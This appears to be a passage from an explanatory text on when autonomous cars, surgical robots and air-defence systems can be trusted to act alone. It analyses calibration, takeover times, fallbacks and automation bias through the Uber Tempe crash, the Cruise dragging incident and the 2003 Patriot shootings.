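A gap of seven points can matter a great deal near the threshold for acting. If a machine reports 98% confidence but the true figure is 91%, the average loss from acting is 9 in the example above, compared with 2 from asking. The published gaps are averages over all levels of confidence, so the gap near 98% could be larger or smaller. Whoever approves the machine should ask for the gap at the threshold it will use.

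### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. It can make a well-chosen threshold fail even when the detector stays the same. Taylor and colleagues looked for thresholds at which an existing camera detector would miss, on average, at most 20% of the objects in an image. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed between 28% and 36% at night.

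Separate, lower thresholds for night could bring the night-time misses back within the limit, but the detector then raised between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A car's software can discard some of those by comparing successive images, which this test did not do. Even so, no threshold in this test gives acceptable numbers of both misses and false alarms. Between 11% and 18% of the objects triggered no detection at any usable threshold, so treating low scores more cautiously would not have found them.

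Shift can also make a system underconfident. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to turn the detector's output into probabilities, which were accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary road images. In fog, however, detections that the model rated about 9% likely to be real were real 17% of the time. A supervisor who knew only that fog makes the system "less reliable" would probably have lowered the scores, which were already too low.

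The problem also arises in surgery. In a robotic appendectomy trial on rabbits, software meant to recognise the phase of the operation from images failed in use. Maps of where a robot may safely work, such as those SurgAM produces, also need careful scoring because the structures the robot must avoid can be small. If a bile duct fills 1% of the picture, a model that marked the entire picture as safe would be right about 99% of it. The useful measure is how often the model marks part of the duct as safe to cut.

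### Objects outside every category

A classifier can choose only among the categories it has. When it encounters something outside them, it may assign one of those categories with high confidence, and then no confidence threshold will catch the mistake.

Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, but ordinary driving datasets contain little of it. The team put objects such as a computer monitor on quiet roads and drove past them with eight cameras and a high-resolution lidar. They staged 68 of their 70 recordings, and the other two show objects they came across by chance, such as a bucket on a highway. Most of the objects were less than a metre high and returned fewer than 50 lidar points on average.

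The researchers then took several methods for spotting unfamiliar objects in photographs and adapted them to lidar. These methods had trouble with the new objects, and the models tended to label them as familiar things with high confidence. The staged objects were deliberately difficult, so the test gives little indication of how often a car would meet one. It does show that high confidence can be no guide to accuracy for objects outside the categories a model was trained on.

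One remedy is to score an object's familiarity separately from its label. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes a method that learns what typical members of each known class look like and flags objects that fit none of them, without training on examples of strange objects. A low familiarity score could then send the case to a person even when the label has 99% confidence, or it could slow the car, since it is often enough for a car to detect something solid in the lane.

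### Recognising a hazard without acting on it

Some newer driving software has no explicit threshold for acting, because a single model turns camera images into a planned path. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six such models by inserting a computer-generated pedestrian or parked car directly into the vehicle's path in real street scenes. They compared each model's plan for the edited scene with its plan for the original, so any change could only come from the inserted object. The objects were easy to see, since an ordinary detector found them in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images.

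The models reacted weakly. Even in the best result of the test, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, the plan was unsafe in 62% of cases. Excluding scenes where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision made little difference. Two of the models write out their reasoning, and for inserted pedestrians they generally identified the hazard but mostly failed to avoid it.

Brief extra training on edited scenes taught one of the other models to brake hard, even for objects it had not seen in training. So that model, at least, had lacked a learned response. Anyone deciding whether to let a machine act alone therefore has to test whether it does the right thing once it has recognised a hazard, as well as whether it is well calibrated.

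### The Tempe crash

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 combined several of these problems. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit, at night and away from any crosswalk. Uber's test car was driving a fixed 11.2-mile loop with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or response |
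|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
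| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software detects an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | (none recorded) | The operator takes the wheel |

The first failure, making no allowance for jaywalking, occurred in the step of listing the machine's choices. Uber had good reason to allow for jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported jaywalkers, and it trained those operators to expect more of them.

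Whenever the software changed its label for an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Without them, it could not work out a direction of travel, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The sensors followed Herzberg for more than five seconds as she walked steadily toward the car's lane, but the software kept discarding the record of her movement. The software was uncertain about the label, but the decision to brake hardly depended on it, because a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object moving into the lane is a reason to slow down.

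The delay before braking comes from the same step, because it reflects how Uber weighed the two kinds of mistake. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software held off braking for one second. Uber said it did this to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking had caused any of those collisions. But the delay used up one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

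That second was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but the car sounded no alert when the delay began. This makes it a failure of the next step, checking whether a person can intervene in time. Uber's design incurred one of the three costs, the delay of asking a person, without using that time to ask the operator.

When the second was over, the software still did not brake hard. Its designers allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, the software was to give an alert and slow the car gradually. In effect, the designers treated every collision as equally bad, whether the car hit someone at 39 mph or at 10. This is another error in weighing outcomes, and it is easy to make when the only outcomes listed are "crash" and "no crash".

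The Volvo that Uber had modified came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. The second problem belongs to the step of deciding who prevails in a disagreement, though the conflict here was between two machines. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

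The last safeguard was the operator, though her inattention is a matter of how supervision is chosen and staffed. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the driving time looking down toward it. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

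The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. That order is hard to accept as a guide for designing such a system. The investigators themselves cite research showing that people are very poor at watching for an automated system's failures and get worse as the failures become rarer. This operator had completed the same loop 73 times, and about five months before the crash Uber had removed the second person from each car. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, observes that the car was in theory at Level 2, where the driver has to watch the road, but that its driver seems to have treated it as Level 3. She was wrong to do so, but Uber had relied on her alone to stop the car in an emergency and rarely checked whether she was watching the road.

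Arizona's role falls under the final step, deciding what evidence is enough. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars with an operator on board, so no official had examined how Uber planned to deal with operator inattention or collisions.

Uber changed most of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software keeps an object's motion history when the label changes, allows for jaywalking, brakes without the one-second delay and brakes hard even if that can only soften a collision. Volvo's emergency braking stays on. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show whether the delay was useful at 45 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.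 Uber's engineers already knew what the software had to recognise, so the simulation was a much easier test than the original drive.

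## Checking whether a person could step in in time

Sending doubtful cases to a person works only if the person can respond before the harm occurs. The operator of Uber's self-driving car in Tempe took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before impact. Anyone who relies on human override has to compare the time a person needs to respond with the time available.

The time budget runs from the first usable warning to the moment it is too late to prevent the harm. In that time, a person has to notice the warning, understand the situation, decide what to do and move a hand or foot. The machine then needs time to respond. A car, for example, does not stop as soon as the driver brakes. An override counts as a safeguard only if all five steps fit between the warning and the harm.

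### Sums for a car and a missile

Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a warning, 2 to understand what is ahead, 1 to decide what to do and 1.5 to get her hands and feet into position. At 30 metres per second, or 67 mph, the car covers 180 metres in those 6 seconds. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres. To stop short of a broken-down truck, she needs the warning when the truck is at least 244 metres away. If the car's software can recognise the truck only from 150 metres, the car will hit it before she can start braking.

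If a ship's radar first detects an incoming missile 20 kilometres away, the missile reaches the ship in 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 22 seconds at 900. The operator has less time than that to decide, because the ship's interceptor must hit the missile at a safe distance. Suppose the interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly that far, so the operator must act within 45 seconds against the slower missile and about 12 seconds against the faster one. If four of the faster missiles arrive together and each needs its own decision, the operator has about 3 seconds for each.

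Twelve seconds is enough time for an operator to press a button, but probably not to ask another unit whether the radar is tracking a friendly aircraft, and making that check is a large part of the reason for having an operator. An estimate of the time she needs should include whatever check she is supposed to make, whether she has to approve the shot or may veto it.

### How long drivers take

The driver's 6 seconds above are invented, but researchers have measured real response times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The experiments timed drivers from a takeover request or a visible hazard to their first braking, steering or button press. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged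 from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Some of the differences in takeover time have clear causes. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, and closed eyes added 1.19. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning. They were also one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment. That is a reason to distrust averages from practised volunteers, since a real driver's first takeover may come after months of uneventful trips.

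Drivers who respond slowly may have been able to respond faster. The slowest average response came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Across the experiments that compared long and short time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time.

A designer also needs to know the spread around each average, and Zhang and colleagues found that it grows as the average rises. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to begin responding, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, about one driver in twelve would need more than 7 seconds, and about two in five would not have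 begun to respond by the end of a time budget equal to the average.

Liang and colleagues treat the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer for the manoeuvre, because a driver who has begun to respond still has to brake or change lanes. Driving researchers usually count the budget up to the collision itself. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took over after 2.65 seconds on average, and the budgets the experimenters recommended left another 6 seconds. Those budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. A longer budget is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

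The same team tested a 7-second time budget in a simulator in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). In the test, 57 people rode at 100 km/h while doing a memory task, until three beeps told them to take over and steer around a crash. Everyone avoided it. Those with 5 to 6 seconds left after taking control braked more gently and felt safer than those with less. Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds in total, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds.

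The researchers conclude that a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds is best, but their design cannot establish this. The time budget was always 7 seconds, so the people with 5 or 6 seconds left were those who had responded within about 2. They may have done better because they were generally quicker to react or faced easier traffic. Finding the best buffer would require varying the time budget.

The danger of a collision can increase after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from recordings of 364 people driving Level 2 cars on real roads. Drivers of these cars are supposed to be watching the road already. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the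 closing speed, fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before.

When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the cases where the gap ahead was closing were still unresolved after five seconds. The recordings include only occasions when a driver stepped in, so they cannot show how often drivers failed to do so.

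### Three seconds' warning inside a vein

Surgery has far less evidence of this kind, but one experiment measured how much warning a robot can give. For *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026), Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues built a robot that pushes and turns a guidewire and catheter through the veins of the head. Doctors already use this route to place the Stentrode by hand. The Stentrode is an electrode implant that records brain signals so that paralysed people can control digital devices.

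The team trained the robot's software entirely in simulation, on varied versions of one person's veins. They then tested it on those veins and on a second person's, both in simulation and in 3D-printed models under X-ray. The first part of the route runs from the jugular vein in the neck to the near end of a large vein under the top of the skull, and the second continues along that vein.

| Part of the route | Simulation, training veins | Simulation, new veins | Printed model, training veins | Printed model, new veins |
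|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, past several junctions | 85.6% | 42.0% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Second, along the large vein | 98.4% | 91.6% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A separate program estimated the probability that the robot would fail within the next 20 control steps and displayed a warning when that probability reached 50%. In simulation, it warned before at least 99.3% of failures and gave false alarms in at most 6.7% of successful runs. Warnings typically came 22 to 27 steps (2.9 to 3.6 seconds) before the failure.

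An average driver needs about three seconds to first touch the brake. A surgeon could probably press a stop pedal in that time, but she would have trouble working out from an X-ray image where the wire had gone and steering it back. Designers should therefore check separately whether a person has time to stop the machine and whether they have time to take over its task.

These three seconds are also not a measured time before injury. A run failed if the wire did not reach its target, and the researchers did not measure the force on the vein wall or whether the wire would have pierced it. Some of the program's near-perfect record may come from predicting that time was about to run out, because its inputs included how far the run had progressed and the only cutoff the researchers describe for simulated test runs is a limit of about 60 seconds.

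The warnings became much less useful in the printed models, because the estimated risk rose during successful runs as well as before failures. In successful runs on the first part of the route, it averaged more than 50% for much of the later portion of the run. Robertshaw and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the physical runs, but a surgeon would learn little from a warning that appeared in so many successful ones. The change from simulated veins to plastic ones was a distribution shift.

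The robot could also withdraw without waiting for the surgeon. If the estimated risk stayed above 80% for six steps in a row, it pulled the guidewire back for the next ten steps. Six steps last 0.8 seconds at the simulation's pace, so the robot would usually react before a person could. The team did not compare runs with and without this rule and does not regard it as a proven safety measure. Pulling back could scrape the vein wall repeatedly or interrupt a run that was about to recover.

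### Why stopping is not always safe

Withdrawing the guidewire is an example of a fallback, which is what a machine does when it can neither continue safely nor get help. The obvious fallback is to stop. Engineers of driverless cars call the stable stopped state at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". Despite the name, the risk in that state does not have to be the lowest possible, as the safety engineer Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

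If a surgical robot has nicked an artery, freezing leaves the patient bleeding. Withdrawing can be worse if the instrument was pressing the vessel shut. The robot may have to hold still and keep up the pressure until a surgeon takes over, which helps only if one is close enough. A car that stops in a live motorway lane may be hit from behind, so pulling over is often better if the software can detect what is beside and underneath the car. An air defence battery that holds fire won't shoot down an airliner by mistake, but it also won't stop a missile.

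The right fallback can depend on the classification that is in doubt. If an air-defence battery's software cannot distinguish an airliner from a missile, no fallback is safe in both cases. A driverless car in San Francisco had the same problem in October 2023.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in the city. The most detailed account of the crash is an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator, together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

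At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light at Fifth and Market Streets. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would clear the lane in time. The software checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the car's path, but not whether the Nissan would hit her.

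The Nissan struck the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. She was carried on its hood and roof, then landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent assumed that a driver needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to such a hazard and a little over a second to brake, so no human driver who reacted when she landed could have stopped before hitting her. The Cruise car could have, but only by braking the moment she landed. It sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

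Exponent concluded that the car may have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been enough to avoid the collision, since the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did. Koopman also objects that the car should not have accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, because this left less time to react to anything unexpected.

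The car ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later it moved again. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay where they were after others, depending on what they had hit, where on the car and how hard, as its recall filing with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, explains. On this occasion the software chose wrongly, for two reasons:

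- It classified the collision as a side impact. Just before contact, the car's lidar could see only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. After a frontal impact, the car would have stayed put.
- It did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, because its map had the edge of that lane wrong.

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not identify or track them. Her body made a wheel slip, and the software treated the slip as a fault in the car and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. If the software had not registered a fault, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

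Remote staff in Arizona connected to the Cruise car within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. One of them saw her on the hood in the slightly delayed video and heard the bumps. Cruise had people who could have recognised the danger, but the car did not wait for them. Koopman argues that after any collision a short wait for remote help is worth the disruption to traffic. He suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to clear the road quickly because its cars had recently blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. He is right about the wait, because the car was in a city street with a 25 mph speed limit, another vehicle had already stopped beside it, and the emergency crew that arrived eight minutes later asked the remote staff to keep it still.

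A safety operator on board could not have reacted in a twentieth of a second either. But an attentive operator would probably have had a foot on the brake after hitting someone, or if not, could have cut short the seven seconds of movement. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would not have driven on without investigating.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company did not mention it in its first meetings with state and federal regulators, relying instead on a video that officials may not have seen properly because of poor internet connections. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left it out. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but its lawyers interviewed only Cruise's side. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the chief executive later resigned. The omission mattered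 for safety as well as trust because it hid the failure of the fallback, the part of the crash caused entirely by the machine.

In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a crash, according to NHTSA (2023). Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported the company's estimate that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives a million miles a month, that is between once every ten months and once every eight years or so.

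### When there is not enough time

A slower car covers less ground while the driver responds and needs less distance to brake. With a 6-second response and 150 metres of warning, she can stop from about 20 metres per second (45 mph), but not from 30 metres per second. A car can begin to slow as soon as its software's confidence drops, before it signals her to take over. A surgical robot can often slow down too, and a guidewire moving at half speed takes twice as long to reach the same hazard. A missile defence system can't gain time this way, because nobody can slow the incoming missile.

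The main remedy for air defence is an earlier warning. If a second radar further out detects the fast missile at 40 kilometres, the operator gains another 22 seconds. Designers can also make the software warn earlier by lowering the level of risk that triggers the warning, but this produces more false alarms. The program in the brain-vein experiment already raised its estimate too readily in the printed models. For cars, Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will take to step in and adding a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. Their formula came closer than a fixed 7 seconds to the time drivers said they wanted, but nobody in the experiment drove with it. It also requires sensors that can detect the problem that far ahead.

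If the time is still too short in some conditions, the approval can bar the machine from operating in them. The brain-vein robot did much better along the large vein than at the junctions before it. If larger tests confirm the difference, a hospital could have the surgeon steer past the junctions and let the robot do the rest. A regulator could restrict a car to roads and weather in which its sensors detect hazards early enough for a driver who reacts slowly to respond.

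If none of these changes gives the person enough time, whoever approves the machine should stop counting the person as a safeguard against that hazard, though the person may still help with others. Cruise's remote staff could not have prevented the car from moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, but they could have told it what to do if it had waited. Whoever approved the car should have required evidence that it would behave safely by itself for at least the first five seconds, and counted on the staff only for what they could do after that.

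## Choosing, training and staffing the human supervision

A supervisor who has time to step in may still approve whatever the machine proposes, stop paying attention or be busy with another machine. Whoever approves the machine for use has to choose a form of supervision that suits the task, then train and employ enough people to carry it out.

### What happens if nobody responds

Crews can switch Patriot, the US Army's main air defence system, between semi-automatic and automatic modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. If the operator freezes, the system can therefore fire only in automatic mode.

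| Form | What the person sees | If she does nothing | Workload | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A proposed action | The machine waits | One decision per action | She agrees by reflex, or the wait itself does harm |
| Veto | An action under way or about to start | The action goes ahead | Constant watching, few decisions | She notices too late, or trusts the machine |
| Assistance on request | A question from the machine | The machine waits or uses its fallback | Irregular | The machine does not recognise that it needs help |
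| Oversight of many machines | A summary screen or a queue of requests | Some machines wait and others carry on, depending on their settings | Low on average, with sharp peaks | One event affects many machines at once |

The choice between requiring an operator's approval and giving the operator a veto should start with the harm that would result if the operator didn't respond. A surgical robot holding a clip next to a duct can usually wait for an answer, so requiring approval suits the moment before it cuts. An air-defense battery facing a real missile cannot wait long, so a veto suits it better, but it will then fire on any false alarm that a distracted operator fails to veto.

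Assistance on request frees people from most of the monitoring, but they never hear about problems the machine misses. The Cruise car in San Francisco began dragging a pedestrian without waiting for an answer from anyone because its software had misread the collision.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulties of human supervision in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Engineers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to check that the machine does it well. They also leave that person the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest.

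Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Skill fades as well, because an operator who only watches gets no practice. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than the ordinary job required. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

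*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* applies this worry to trainee surgeons. If software prompts a trainee at every step, she may finish an operation without learning the anatomy or how to recover from a mistake. The paper offers no data on how often this happens, but it suggests a good test, which is to switch off the guidance and see whether she can still operate.

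Automation bias is a different problem because it affects people who are paying attention. They accept the machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Suppose a robot mislabels a duct once in 100 operations, and a surgeon judging the same images alone would be wrong once in 10. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 1,000 operations. But if seeing the robot's label leads her to accept half of its mistakes, both will be wrong once in 200. She can avoid some of these errors by naming the duct before she sees the label, which takes a few seconds.

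### What the experiments measured

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone watched the same four recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. They could intervene once in each by giving the robot a new destination. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

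The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stalled, while experienced people gave it time to free itself. Robots redirected by novices did not explore a significantly larger area than a robot left alone. Those redirected by the intermediate and experienced groups did better. In one of the four tunnels, though, the robot did better without human help.

Novices were about as confident as experts (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), while the intermediate group scored only 4.2. Choosing supervisors by confidence would therefore have excluded some of the more useful ones.

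The study had only five experts, and 8 of the 27 people gave no confidence rating. The main analysis treated each person's four runs as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The study compared people with different backgrounds, so it cannot show how a person's interventions change as they learn.

In medicine, the clearest figures come from reading scans rather than from surgery. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures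 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

A machine that misleads people in this way can still improve their work on average. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. With effects of that size, feedback helps overall if it is right more than about 26% of the time. For students, whose accuracy wrong feedback lowered by 9.6 points, the threshold is about 42%. But averages are a poor guide when a surgical cut is irreversible, because a correct label in one patient does not make up for a severed bile duct in another.

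Surgeons show a similar tendency when they judge written advice. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate language models' answers to 15 difficult heart cases, then showed them experts' answers. The surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way. Most of their initial errors came from accepting plausible but incorrect reasoning.

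In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task, identifying aircraft, with some receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore increase a crew's trust in AI without improving its judgement of when to trust it.

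These participants were members of the public, not soldiers in combat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, says that neither excessive trust nor excessive distrust of military decision aids has been tested enough. It also notes that today's AI errors are often plausible rather than obvious, which makes excessive trust the more pressing worry.

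In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drove into the object while looking at it, so a camera that checks where a driver is looking would have rated them as attentive. They had apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

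### The Patriot shootings of 2003

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. An engineer told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where software can mistake many more things for a missile.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not approve the shots fast enough. Some batteries fired at targets that did not exist. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that soldiers had no part in the decision to fire until their units switched to a manual mode. Hawley says that the Army still trusted automatic mode after the war. It did not act on his written warnings from 1992, and it later reduced its crews' training and experience.

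Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains what went wrong. Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by a description broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and the Tornado matched it. The description would have been much narrower if it had been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

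The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. Its transponder had probably lost power without warning the crew. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, which nobody had loaded into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

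The soldiers had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They followed their rules for self-defence when they fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the soldiers had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time for the decision at less than 10 seconds. He may have counted only the last stage of the decision. A minute might have been long enough to radio the other battery, but 10 seconds would not have been.

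Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, near Karbala, two batteries and a command centre all reported an incoming missile where there was only a US Navy F/A-18. Because their reports matched, they became "increasingly confident", according to a military summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

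But their reports were not independent. *Machine Failing* (2024), a history of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to one another could produce a false missile track when they followed the same aircraft.

In Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare and thought he still had to approve the shot, but the system was in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at once unless someone vetoes it. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to the F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to the military summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

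US Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two allied aircraft in the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It counted some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile. Crews were using a system and habits designed for heavy missile attacks in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

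The board found three shortfalls:

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software.

It recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to match.

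Hawley's inquiry began when a general asked how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He found that crews had practised drills rather than judgement, and that inexperienced people often filled key positions. An Army board of inquiry likewise concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley thinks that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

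*Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. The developers sought soldiers' feedback only at the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army didn't correct the fault or teach crews about it. On this view, more experienced operators would still have had too little time and information to overrule the machine.

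That argument is persuasive for the F/A-18, where several displays showed the same false missile, but less so for the Tornado, where waiting would probably have saved the airmen even if the soldiers had never identified the object. Still, training cannot remove the risk that a crew that waits could die if the missile is real.

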